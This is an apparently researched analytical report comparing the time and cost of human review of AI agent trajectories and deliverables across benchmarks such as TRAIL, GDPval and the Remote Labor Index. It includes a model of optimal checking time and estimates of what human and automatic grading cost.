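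Zhang, Yin and colleagues labelled 184 failed episodes in a dataset called Who&When. The tasks came from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming web tasks. Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work:

(30.9 + 30.2 + 23.2) × 60 ÷ 184 = 27.5 person-minutes per trajectory

The 27.5 minutes is the total for all three experts. They split the trajectories equally, discussed the labels they were unsure about (15% to 30% of each expert's work), and then each checked another expert's labels. A first reading must therefore have averaged less than 27.5 minutes. If the final check took as long as the first reading and the discussions took no time, each reading averaged about 14 minutes.

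Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) include both studies in a comparison of labelling times in *MAADBENCH*, but they describe the 27.5 minutes as the time per annotator and say that all three experts labelled every trajectory. At that rate the experts would have needed about 253 hours in total, not 84.3. They also give a single figure of 115 person-minutes for TRAIL, the midpoint of its two totals. About four-fifths of TRAIL's trajectories come from GAIA, so the weighted average is closer to 112.

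Who&When's figure is low partly because of which trajectories the team chose. Half of them have 10 steps or fewer, and the team left out most of the GAIA episodes from one system because its long logs were too complex to annotate. However, the experts sometimes had to revisit the websites an agent had used, to tell whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it.

The trajectories in LongRCA Bench are much longer, yet reading one typically took only 30 to 40 minutes.

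| Trajectories | Average steps | Minutes for one reading | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, GAIA | 8.3 | 30 (reported average) | 217 |
| TRAIL, SWE-bench | 32.6 | 40 (reported average) | 74 |
| Who&When | 22.2 | Under 27.5 (from total hours) | Under 74 |
| LongRCA Bench | 156.3 | 30–40 (reported as typical) | 12–15 |

The studies count steps differently, and the LongRCA annotators had only one error to find. They also had AI-written summaries of the agents' activity to help them navigate. Still, the differences in time per step are so large that people almost certainly read long trajectories less closely.

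### Ratios above 100%

These studies timed the reading but not a person doing the tasks, so calculating a review ratio requires a task time from another source. METR's figure is 30 minutes for SWE-bench issues in the range of 15 minutes to an hour. A 40-minute reading is 133% of that time, and the 120 person-minutes with all four checks are 400%. The table shows how the ratio changes with the task time.

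| Task time | GAIA, one reading (30 minutes) | SWE-bench, one reading (40 minutes) | SWE-bench with four checks (120 person-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 300% | 400% | 1,200% |
| 15 minutes | 200% | 267% | 800% |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 133% | 400% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% | 200% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% | 100% |

The 133% figure is a reported average divided by an estimate, and the two cover different issues. METR's 30-minute estimate is for SWE-bench Verified, whereas TRAIL uses SWE-bench Lite, a different subset of the same benchmark. The ratio would probably be lower for a newcomer to the code, who would need longer to fix the issue. Even so, reading a record once takes longer than fixing any issue that a developer can resolve in less than 40 minutes.

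For GAIA, reading the record once takes longer than the task if a person could answer the question in under 30 minutes. With the four checks, review takes longer than any task a person could do in under 110 minutes. For Who&When, the experts' combined review time exceeds the task time if the task takes a person less than 27.5 minutes.

A trajectory's length depends on what the agent did, so a task that a person could finish quickly can still produce a long one. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) shows an episode in which several agents worked on a trivia question. They went through eight search cycles, arriving at Charlie Chaplin and then Marlon Brando, before they found the correct answer, Bill McCutcheon. A person answering the question might never look up Chaplin or Brando, and someone judging only the answer would check one name, but a reviewer of the trajectory has to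 follow all the searches.

Failed runs can be especially long because agents often continue after they have lost any realistic chance of success. Zhao and colleagues marked the step after which each failed agent never recovered, and found that only 18% stopped soon afterwards. Another 24% mainly tried to fix the wrong problem, for a median of 21 further steps. Those steps don't advance the task, but a reviewer has to read them before concluding that the agent never recovered.

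An average GAIA trajectory in TRAIL contains about 287,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models process. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it all would take about 14 hours, so the annotators could finish in 30 minutes only by skipping most of it. Much of the text is probably repetition, since each call to a model usually includes the conversation so far.

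### What half an hour buys on a long trajectory

LongRCA Bench gives the best evidence of how reliable such readings are. Its 1,140 failed trajectories come from software repair, command-line work, travel planning, online services and web browsing. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science read the task, the complete trajectory and the benchmark's verdict, then named the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error first appeared. For 294 trajectories, two or three students did this independently, which gives 310 pairs of answers.

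| Distance between the two chosen steps | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1–5 steps | 10.0% |
| 6–20 steps | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% |

Agreement of 40.3% is far above chance. Two people choosing at random from 145 steps, the median length, would pick the same one less than 1% of the time. But when the students disagreed, their choices were within five steps of each other only 17% of the time.

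Many of the large gaps came from disagreements about which agent was to blame. The students named the same agent in 66.1% of pairs, and in those pairs they chose the same step 59% of the time. When they blamed different agents, the steps they chose were a median of 42 steps apart. If one agent gives a poor instruction and another carries it out, for example, a reviewer has to decide whether the instruction already contained the error. A reviewer with half an hour is therefore more likely to identify the agent that needs fixing than the exact step where it failed.

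Some of the small disagreements may not matter. In the travel example, the accommodation agent misread several prices in one output, which the trajectory splits into separate steps. The official answer is step 73, where the first misreading appears, but the rental the team later booked appears at step 74. A reviewer who chose step 74 would have understood the failure just as well.

If a second person also read the trajectory, the total would be 60–80 person-minutes, and the two would name different steps about 60% of the time. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had two experts settle the disagreements by checking the trajectories and the students' written reasons. They then re-examined every trajectory and discarded 60 of 1,200 because the cause remained ambiguous or the label was invalid or poorly supported. The typical 30–40 minutes does not appear to include this work. The study did not vary reading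 time, so it can't show whether students would have agreed more often if they had spent two hours on a trajectory.

TRAIL's checkers changed only 5–6% of the steps they reviewed, which suggests its labels are more consistent. But they were revising existing labels, and it is easier to agree with a label than to find the same cause independently. The annotators also found errors in only 575 of the 1,987 steps (29%), so a checker could have approved every error-free step and still missed many disputes about the others.

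AI models are quicker but less reliable. The best method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested on the full benchmark found the official step in 24.1% of trajectories. Because people so often disagree, it is fairer to compare the method with individual students than with a perfect score. On trajectories that more than one student had read, it matched a randomly chosen student's step 23.5% of the time on average, while two students matched each other in 40.3% of pairs. With stronger models, the same method found the official step in up to 31.5% of a smaller sample.

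### Drafts written by AI models

A model can also draft the labels before people decide them. Zhao and colleagues did this for 1,794 trajectories with more than 63,000 steps, because they considered manual annotation alone too expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each trajectory and cited evidence for them. Human annotators then read the complete trajectory, checked the evidence and decided every label. Two people did this independently for each of the 1,184 failed episodes.

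The paper's description of this process doesn't include the annotators' hours or a comparison with people who worked without drafts, so it is unclear how much time the drafts saved. The annotators still had to read everything, which limits the possible saving. If reading a failed trajectory without a draft took 30 minutes, reading all of them twice would take 1,184 hours. If a draft cut each reading to 20 minutes, the total would still be 789 hours.

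The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). The failed trajectories averaged 42 steps, fewer than in LongRCA Bench, and this may have made them easier to judge. Both annotators also started from the same draft, so if Claude had chosen a plausible but wrong step and both accepted it, they would have agreed on the wrong answer. Having some annotators label the same trajectories without a draft would separate these effects and show how much time the drafts saved.

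In Annotrace, a tool for labeling records of agent runs, a model proposes labels for each run in three to five seconds, and a person can then change them. Huang and colleagues report that two models agreed on 91% of 22 labels, but they did not measure how long people take to correct a model's labels.

Ma and colleagues avoid human reading by building tasks whose correct steps they know in advance. Their agents solve escape-room puzzles made up of small problems in mathematics, coding and planning, and software compares each action with the known answer. Once the puzzles existed, labelling 5,200 trajectories took no human time. This method works for research on how agents fail, but a client who asks for a market analysis or a legal memo has no list of correct steps to compare with the agent's.

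## Why the ratio differs between kinds of work

The ratios below range from 0.4% to 400%. "Measured" means software or a timesheet recorded the time. "Reported" means a study or its workers gave a figure from memory or without explaining how they recorded it. An estimate is based on someone's judgment or an assumed speed.

| Artifact | Domain | Reviewer's job | Review time | Task time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
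| Deliverable | Professional work (GDPval) | Rank two or more | 109 minutes, measured | 404 minutes, reported | 27% |
| Deliverable | Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | Accept or reject | 11.4 minutes, reported | 28.9 hours, reported | 0.7% |
| Deliverable | Freelance projects | Accept or reject | 20 minutes, limit | 28.9 hours, reported | 1.2% |
| Two deliverables | Freelance projects | Compare agents | 17.4 minutes, reported | 28.9 hours, reported | 1.0% |
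| Two deliverables | Freelance projects | Compare agents | 30 minutes, limit | 28.9 hours, reported | 1.7% |
| Small code fix | METR's own code, maintainers | Score from 0 to 1 | 3.5 minutes, reported | 8.75 minutes, measured on four issues | 40% |
| Small code fix | METR's own code, contractors | Score from 0 to 1 | 8 minutes, reported | 89 minutes, measured on four issues | 9% |
| 500-line code change | Open-source libraries | Read every line | 2.5 hours, estimated | 1.3 hours, reported | 192% |
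| Replicated paper | Machine learning (PaperBench) | Score every criterion | 12–50 hours, estimated | 48 hours, measured, for a partial replication | 25–104% |
| Replicated paper | Machine learning (PaperBench) | Score every criterion | 12–50 hours, estimated | 116 hours, estimated, for a full one | 10–43% |
| New research paper | Machine learning | Review in depth | 2–5 days, estimated | 1–3 months, estimated | 3–24% |
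| Research report | Computer science | Read and rank | 16 minutes, reported | 16 hours, estimated | 2% |
| Research report | Computer science | Trace all 60 claims | 10 hours 16 minutes, estimated | 16 hours, estimated | 64% |
| Conference paper | Machine learning | Write one peer review | 2 hours, estimated | 500 hours, estimated | 0.4% |
| Trajectory | Software repair (TRAIL) | Mark every error | 40 minutes, reported | 30 minutes, estimated | 133% |
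| Trajectory | Software repair (TRAIL) | Mark errors, then check four times | 120 person-minutes, reported | 30 minutes, estimated | 400% |

No row divides a measured review time by a measured task time, but some of the differences between ratios are too large for poor data to explain. GDPval's ratio is 41 times the Remote Labor Index's, because its reviews take 9.6 times as long and its tasks take less than a quarter as long. It would still be about seven times as high with the lowest estimate for GDPval and half the reported task time for the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

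### What the reviewer has to decide

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two grading methods on the same tasks, with the same pool of reviewers. Fifty-one practising lawyers judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour. Each task had three answers, each at a different level of quality. The lawyers alternated between scoring the answers against a rubric and comparing them in pairs. The median time was 4.73 minutes per rubric score and 1.92 minutes per comparison. Both methods needed three judgments per task, so a typical task took roughly 14 minutes with a rubric and 6 minutes with comparisons.

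The comparisons also matched the intended order of quality more often than the rubrics did (66.9% of the time against 54.2%, with 50% expected from guessing). But the better answers were usually longer. When the team rewrote the weaker answers to reverse which was longer, it estimated that about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Some lawyers may have been quick because they preferred the longer answer, in which case they saved part of the time by reviewing less carefully.

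The 2.5-fold difference that Yang and colleagues found is the best evidence of how much the grading method alone affects review time. However, they studied single answers, not the results of long agent runs, and they don't report how long a lawyer would take to write one. Other studies that changed the reviewer's job found effects of similar size. Remote Labor Index evaluators took 1.5 times as long to compare two agents' work as to accept or reject one agent's, and experts took about twice as long to judge a research report when they also checked some of its claims.

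Reviews may take much longer when the reviewer has to find every error. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators took 40 minutes to review a software-repair trajectory, while METR's contractors took 8 minutes to score a code fix. Both jobs concern software, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. But a trajectory is also much longer than a code fix, and the two groups of reviewers had different backgrounds, which may also contribute.

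### Reference deliverables, size, faults and familiarity

Reviewers in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index had a human expert's deliverable to look at, so having this reference can't explain the gap between the two. A reference takes time to read but makes it easier to see what is missing, so it could lengthen or shorten a review. No study in the table timed the same reviewers with and without one. The Remote Labor Index averages suggest that evaluators spent only about 5 minutes on the brief, input files and reference together, so reading the reference probably added little time to those reviews.

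More material should take longer to review, but the effect of length is hard to isolate. In TRAIL, the GAIA trajectories averaged 8.3 steps and took 30 minutes to review, while the SWE-bench ones averaged 32.6 steps and took 40 minutes. If length explains the whole difference, each step adds about 25 seconds to a fixed 27 minutes. At that rate, the 156-step trajectories in LongRCA Bench would take 91 minutes, but students typically read them in 30 to 40 minutes. The students had to find only one decisive error, and this easier task may have saved more time than the extra length added.

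The length of a PaperBench review depends partly on how finely the designers divided the rubric, which reflects how much guidance they thought a grader needed. Starace and colleagues note that a more reliable judge would need less finely divided criteria.

Obvious faults shorten a review, at least when the reviewer can stop at the first serious one. Poor presentation lengthens it, even when the work is correct. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their procedures, evidence and conclusions. The agents described at length how they had reached an answer but were less clear about what the evidence showed. They also wrote in sentence fragments and formatted cells badly, which made the workpapers harder to review. The study did not time this extra effort.

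The clearest cause is familiarity with the code. METR's maintainers had a ratio of 40%, compared with 9% for its contractors, because knowing the code shortened the work more than it shortened the review. Both percentages are rough because the scoring averages cover more issues than the four with work times.

### Why domain and grading method are hard to separate

Researchers usually choose a grading method to suit the work, so domain and method change together. The Remote Labor Index dropped rubrics because much of what clients want from a design is hard to write down. PaperBench uses rubrics because a replication divides into parts that a grader can check. If grading a PaperBench replication takes far longer than judging a freelance project from the Remote Labor Index, the cause could be the research being graded, the rubric or both.

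Differences in review time remain even between studies with similar grading methods. Comparing deliverables took 6.3 times as long in GDPval as in the Remote Labor Index. The two studies used reviewers with different expertise and different kinds of files, and only the Remote Labor Index published a time limit for its evaluators. The quality of the work also differed. GPT-5 beat the human expert in 39% of GDPval comparisons, while the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

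A study would need to vary these causes one at a time to separate their effects. For example, GDPval's graders could each rank a random half of the deliverables and accept or reject the rest. JudgmentBench comes close to this design, but only in law. Repeating it with code changes or spreadsheets would show whether rubrics take 2.5 times as long for those tasks too.

### Whether longer tasks have lower ratios

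Suppose every review has a fixed part, such as reading the request, and a part that grows with the task. If the fixed part takes *F* minutes and the growing part is a share *b* of the task time *H*, then

review time = *F* + *bH*

review ratio = *F* ÷ *H* + *b*

The ratio falls as tasks lengthen, but never below *b*. GDPval's averages give one equation, 109 = *F* + 404*b*, which many pairs of *F* and *b* satisfy. The table shows three of these pairs and the ratio each implies for a short task and a long one.

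| Fixed part | Share of task time | Ratio for a 2-hour task | Ratio for a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 50 minutes | 15% | 56% | 17% |
| 109 minutes | 0% | 91% | 5% |

All three fit the published averages exactly, yet they imply anything from 2 to 11 hours of review for a week's work. Adding the Remote Labor Index as a second point doesn't help. A straight line through both averages slopes downwards and reaches zero at 31.5 hours, so it predicts negative review times for longer projects. The line mostly reflects differences between the two benchmarks, not the effect of length.

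Settling the question would require reliable task times as well as a review time for every task. Patwardhan and colleagues give a median of 5 hours for the 220 public GDPval tasks, but later estimates in *Joules-to-GDP* give 2.34 hours. If an expert overestimates how long a task takes, the task looks longer than it is and its ratio of review time to task time looks lower. Random errors in task times would therefore make the ratio appear to fall with length even if it were the same for every task.

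The fixed part of review time may also grow. *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 tasks with a median estimated time of 4 hours. These tasks are less than twice as long as GDPval's, but they have a median of six reference files, compared with one for GDPval. If a reviewer has to open all of these files, review time could grow faster than task time.

Reviewers can also keep review time from growing in step with the work by checking only a sample of it. In audit firms, reviewers choose what to examine instead of repeating every procedure, and Huang and colleagues designed their rubrics to imitate this, with an average of ten checks per workpaper. If each check took 3 minutes, ten checks would take 17% as long as preparing a 3-hour workpaper and 5% as long as preparing a 10-hour one, but more of the longer workpaper would go unchecked.

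Longer workpapers also had more errors. The three types that auditors estimated would take at least 6 hours had average pass rates of 4% to 17% across agents, while the five shorter types had rates of 52% to 95%. A reviewer who knew this would probably check the long ones more carefully, which would offset some of the fall in the ratio. These workpapers share a format and range from 2 to 12 hours of estimated work, so timing their reviews would be a good way to test the effect of length.

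### A model of how much checking is worthwhile

The 3.6x ceiling on GPT-5's speedup in GDPval takes review time as given. In the same October 2026 essay, Lijo also models how long a reviewer should spend. He treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. If a draft contains an error, the reviewer takes *κ* minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup>

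If *κ* is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first 5 minutes, another 23% in the next 5 and another 9% in the 5 after that. At some point, another minute of checking is likely to find too few errors to be worth the time.

Let *q* be the agent's error rate, meaning the share of drafts that contain an error. Let *c* be the minutes lost if an error escapes and *r* the minutes needed to repair one that the reviewer finds. After *V* minutes, one more minute finds an error with probability (*q* ÷ *κ*)e<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup> and saves *c* − *r* minutes when it does. Checking should stop when the expected saving falls to one minute, which happens at

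*V*\* = *κ* ln(*q* ÷ *q*†), where *q*† = *κ* ÷ (*c* − *r*)

The threshold *q*† is the error rate below which checking doesn't pay at all. In Lijo's example, an escaped error costs 600 minutes and a repair takes 10, so with *κ* at 5 minutes the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The best checking times for two error rates are

*q* = 30%: 5 × ln(30 ÷ 0.85) = 17.8 minutes

*q* = 3%: 5 × ln(3 ÷ 0.85) = 6.3 minutes

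A tenfold improvement in the agent saves 11.5 minutes of checking but doesn't make the finished work more reliable. Because the reviewer checks less, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. Further improvement reduces the number of errors that get through only once the agent's error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent has reached that point takes 352 checked drafts with no errors.

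These values are illustrative, not measured. The model assumes that each draft has at most one important error, that repairs succeed, that the reviewer knows the error rate, and that the chance of finding an error follows the curve above. Lijo found that the logarithmic formula does not hold for other curves, but that underestimating the error rate still never leads a reviewer to check more.

The formula doesn't include task time, but errors are presumably harder to find in a longer deliverable. If *κ* rises from 5 to 20 minutes, making the search four times as slow, and the costs stay the same, the best checking time at a 30% error rate rises from 17.8 to 43.6 minutes. That is only 2.4 times as long, so the review ratio falls if the task is four times as long. If mistakes in the longer task also cost four times as much to leave in place, after allowing for repairs, checking time quadruples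 and the ratio doesn't change.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings, and could look up one line of a filing at a time. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as a loss of 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, and was worthwhile if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

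When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer made more lookups on average as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of 120 reviews, it looked up either none or all nine of the figures in the brief. It checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews at a 2% error rate, everything in 54% of reviews at 5%, and everything in all reviews at 10% or more.

Partial checking would have caught some errors. In a separate test on drafts with planted errors, one lookup caught 32% of the errors, three caught 48%, and nine caught all of them. The reviewer seems to have decided whether to do a full check by working out whether it was worthwhile.

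The reviewer also trusted the error rate it was given. When the true rate was 30% but the instructions gave it as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the 3% claim as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the figure unverified and still checked nothing.

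The experiment shows nothing directly about people because it tested only one AI model. The "minutes" were numbers that the model's instructions told it to weigh, not time that anyone spent. People also rarely know an agent's error rate, and they may get tired or bored. Still, the result suggests caution about averages. If reviewers check half of the figures on average, each may be checking half of the figures in every brief, or half of the reviewers may be checking everything while the rest check nothing.

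### Whether better agents need less checking

According to Lijo's formula, better agents need less checking, but *Remote Labor Index* predicts longer reviews as agents improve.

The two predictions assume different stopping rules. Lijo's reviewer decides in advance how long to spend and keeps reading after finding an error, so the time depends on how likely an error seemed at the start. Remote Labor Index evaluators could stop at the first critical flaw, so they spent less time on bad work than on good work, which took the full time.

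The table compares the two rules, again with *κ* at 5 minutes and *q*† at 0.85%. In one version of the early-stopping rule, the reviewer reads for 20 minutes unless they find a fault sooner. In the other, the reviewer stops once the chance that a fault remains falls to 0.85%. The highest error rate matches the 2025 version of Manus on the Remote Labor Index, and the 58.7% matches the score reported for Claude Fable 5.2.

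| Error rate | Keeps reading for the planned time | Stops at the first fault, or after 20 minutes | Stops at the first fault, or when more checking doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 23.7 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| 58.7% | 21.2 minutes | 11.1 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 15.5 minutes | 15.2 minutes |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 19.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 19.9 minutes | 0 minutes |

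If reviewers always spend 20 minutes on good work, the average review gets longer each time the agent improves. If they can stop sooner when they decide a draft is probably fine, review time rises at first and then falls. In this example, it peaks when about a third of drafts contain a serious fault, though different costs or search times would move the peak. Predictions that review time will rise and that it will fall can therefore both be right, at different stages of an agent's improvement.

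The same improvement can shorten review for one person and lengthen it for another. When Huang and colleagues had agents review and correct 45 completed workpapers, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, raised the share that passed from 28.9% to 62.2%. In Lijo's example, this would save about 3 minutes for a person who then read each workpaper for the planned time, but the average review would take about 3 minutes longer for someone who stopped at the first fault.

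An evaluator who only needs a verdict can stop early, but an employer who plans to use the work usually needs to know everything that is wrong with it. Review times for weak agents on the Remote Labor Index therefore probably understate how long an employer would take to review the same deliverables. They are also a poor guide to how the employer's review time would change as agents improve.

Even a reviewer who reads for the planned time could need longer to check a better agent's work if the remaining faults are harder to find. An empty file is much quicker to notice than a malformed 3D model behind an attractive picture. If the average search time rose from 5 to 20 minutes at a 30% error rate, checking would take more than 40 minutes under either Lijo's rule or the early-stopping rule without a fixed limit. That is longer than the 24 minutes Lijo's reviewer would spend on work that nearly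 always had an obvious fault.

No study in the table reports review times for both weak and strong agents under the same grading method. The Remote Labor Index could readily do so, because its evaluators have judged agents with pass rates from 2.5% to over 15% on the same projects. Publishing their review times separately for accepted and rejected work would show how much longer good deliverables take to review, and whether faults have become harder to find.

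## What one graded episode costs

The cost of grading one episode is the reviewers' pay plus a share of what it cost to set up the grading:

cost = *R* × *p* × *n* + *F* ÷ *N*

*R* is review time in hours, *p* is hourly pay and *n* is the number of reviewers. *F* covers fixed costs, such as recruiting and training reviewers, writing rubrics and building the grading platform, and *N* is the number of graded episodes that share them. If two reviewers at $60 an hour each spend 30 minutes on an episode, and $5,000 in fixed costs is spread over 500 episodes, each episode costs $60 in pay plus $10 in fixed costs.

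### How much of the price is pay

Published prices for human review range from about $9 to $86 per item, but they assume different rates of pay. Patwardhan and colleagues put a GDPval review at $86 for 109 minutes, or about $47 an hour, using the median wage for each occupation. Ma and colleagues put a TRAIL trajectory at about $38 and a Who&When trajectory at about $9.20. They applied $20 an hour to both, less than half the GDPval rate, so that they could compare the datasets. This was not the annotators' actual pay.

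*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives review times but no price. Three experts labeled each of 289 trajectories in a dataset called MP-Bench. Each expert took about 31 minutes per trajectory from hand-built systems (33 steps on average) and 14 minutes per trajectory from automatically generated systems (8 steps on average). Labeling took about 346 hours in total, or 72 person-minutes per trajectory.

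*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports 212.5 hours of review for 850 screen recordings of people using computers. That is exactly 15 minutes per recording, so the total may be based on a standard allowance rather than logged times. Reviewers only had to confirm that each recording failed to satisfy an instruction taken from a similar task. Even so, the review took longer than the 166 hours of recorded work, a review ratio of 128%.

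The table prices all these reviews at the same three rates, without fixed costs.

| Item | Person-minutes | At $20 an hour | At $50 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval comparison | 109 (logged) | $36 | $91 | $182 |
| TRAIL trajectory | 115 (reported) | $38 | $96 | $192 |
| MP-Bench trajectory | 72 (reported) | $24 | $60 | $120 |
| Remote Labor Index project, three verdicts | 34 (reported) | $11 | $29 | $57 |
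| Who&When trajectory | 27.5 (from total hours) | $9 | $23 | $46 |
| AgentHorizon recording | 15 (from total hours) | $5 | $13 | $25 |
| PaperBench replication | 720 (assumed) | $240 | $600 | $1,200 |

Reviewing a GDPval comparison costs $86, and reviewing a TRAIL trajectory costs $38. The difference comes entirely from pay, since at equal pay the TRAIL review would cost slightly more. TRAIL costs more than Who&When only because its reviews take longer. GDPval's published price is 9.4 times Who&When's because its reviewers spend 4 times as long and are assumed to earn 2.4 times as much per hour.

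### What graders earn

Studies that describe their graders' pay tend to be vague. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* says only that its experts received "competitive rates". The clearest figures are the average of $31 an hour that Hwang's computer scientists earned and the minimum of $40 an hour for GDPval's graders. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) assumes a much lower rate of $15 an hour, but that is for annotators completing 110 tasks of about three hours each, not grading them.

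Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate what their experts cost, because they recruited unusually experienced people. Wages also leave out benefits and any recruitment agency fees. The $100 an hour in the examples below is a round figure for a senior professional, not a published rate for graders.

### Spreading the fixed costs

Fixed costs, such as recruiting and screening experts, can exceed the reviewers' pay when a team grades only a few episodes. GDPval's experts had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz before they could start. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks.

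Writing rubrics adds to the cost of each graded episode. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that depend on drawings, scans, maps and charts. An expert spent 3 to 8 hours on each task, gathering the input files, solving it and writing a rubric with an average of 71 criteria. At $100 an hour, that is $300 to $800 per task. Singh and colleagues ran four models once on each task, so each graded episode's share would be $75 to $200. With 40 models, the share would fall to between $7.50 and $20. Part of this cost is for creating the task, which a company grading its own agents' work would not need to do.

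### A full GDPval grading round

Grading one model on GDPval takes nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks:

220 × 9 = 1,980 comparisons

1,980 × 109 minutes ≈ 3,600 hours

1,980 × $86 ≈ $170,000

This is an upper estimate at median wages because it applies 109 minutes, the average for a grader's first look at a task, to every comparison. If the same three graders judged all three of a model's attempts at each task, only 660 of the comparisons would be first looks. If the others took half as long, the round would cost about $114,000. At one hour per comparison, slightly less than the reported overall average, it would cost about $94,000. Higher pay could cancel these savings, since 3,600 hours at $100 an hour would cost $360,000.

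The upper estimate for all seven models in the 2025 comparison is about $1.2 million. Graders could rank more than two deliverables at once, so the actual cost may have been much lower.

A smaller round would still give a usable score. With one comparison per task, the upper cost estimate falls to about $19,000, and a win rate of 39% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Nine comparisons per task would reduce the margin to about 2 points if they were all independent. But a task that suits the model is likely to produce several wins, so the extra $151,000 may improve precision by less than that.

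### Pricing 100 episodes

Suppose a company runs an agent 100 times on tasks that would each take a professional 8 hours, and one reviewer, paid $100 an hour, judges each deliverable.

| Review ratio | Review time per episode | Cost per episode | Cost of 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14 minutes | $24 | $2,400 |
| 27% | 2 hours 10 minutes | $216 | $21,600 |
| 100% | 8 hours | $800 | $80,000 |

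With three reviewers per deliverable, the cost at a 27% ratio rises to $64,800.

Running the agent is usually much cheaper than reviewing its work. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tested agents on 130 healthcare and finance tasks. The finance tasks would take a professional an estimated 16.6 hours on average. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $11.47 per finance attempt, not counting the grading. If a reviewer paid $100 an hour took 27% as long as the task itself, the ratio in GDPval, the review would cost $448, 39 times as much as the attempt. A review that took 3% as long as the task would cost $50.

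These prices make human grading impractical for a large benchmark. Finley and colleagues planned 19,500 attempts, five at every task for each of 30 model configurations, and used an AI judge instead of human reviewers. Human review would have cost about $8.1 million at a 27% ratio and $0.9 million at 3%.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 24% of DAYJOB attempts, which is below GDPval's break-even rate. If 24 of the 100 deliverables in the example were acceptable, and each review cost 27% as much as having a person do the task, the reviews would cost $900 per acceptable deliverable, compared with $800 for a person to do the task. But DAYJOB requires a deliverable to meet every criterion, and many employers would accept work with a minor fault.

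### What automatic graders save

PaperBench's automatic judge cost about $66 per paper in 2025, compared with $600 for 12 hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour. A version of the judge that used OpenAI's larger o1 model cost more than the expert, at $830 per paper, and raised the F1 score only from 0.83 to 0.84.

Labelling a trajectory can cost far less. Ma and colleagues cite an average of $1.80 per trajectory, with a range of $0.37 to $4.14, for MAST, a dataset of agent failures that also used o1 as its judge. These figures exclude the cost of having people check a subset of the labels.

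Checking an automatic grader against human experts is a fixed cost. Singh and colleagues had three experts each grade the same 50 deliverables to test their grader. If each of those 150 reviews had cost as much as a GDPval review, the test would have cost $12,900, or about $16 for each of the 800 episodes in their main results.

### What automatic graders lose

GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The loss of accuracy from using the automatic grader is larger than this 5-point gap. The assumptions that put a human grader's accuracy at 82% put the automatic grader's at about 74%, so it would choose the worse deliverable 26% of the time instead of 18%. OpenAI also excluded some tasks because the automatic grader had no internet access, could run code only in Python and had trouble with sounds other than speech.

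Singh and colleagues report much higher agreement in 2026, using the same measure. Their grader, an agent running GPT-6 Luna, looks at the pages of a deliverable and runs code to inspect its contents. Its verdicts matched the experts' 96.2% of the time, while experts matched each other 99.8% of the time. But these graders checked facts, such as whether a value fell within a stated tolerance, whereas GDPval's graders judge which deliverable is better. Much of the difficult judgment had already gone into writing the rubric, so part of the time saved in grading was spent earlier, in the 3 to 8 hours it took to prepare each task.

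The grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those most had passed. These errors partly cancel out in a total score, and the grader's scores for whole deliverables closely tracked the experts' (a correlation of 0.97). The errors matter more if a deliverable has to meet every criterion. With 57 criteria, about the median for DAYJOB's finance tasks, a grader that wrongly failed 2.1% of them at random would pass a flawless deliverable only 30% of the time. DAYJOB uses a different judge and real errors probably cluster, so this example does not show how far off DAYJOB's scores are. Singh and colleagues avoid reporting all-or-nothing scores partly because one grading error can change the result.

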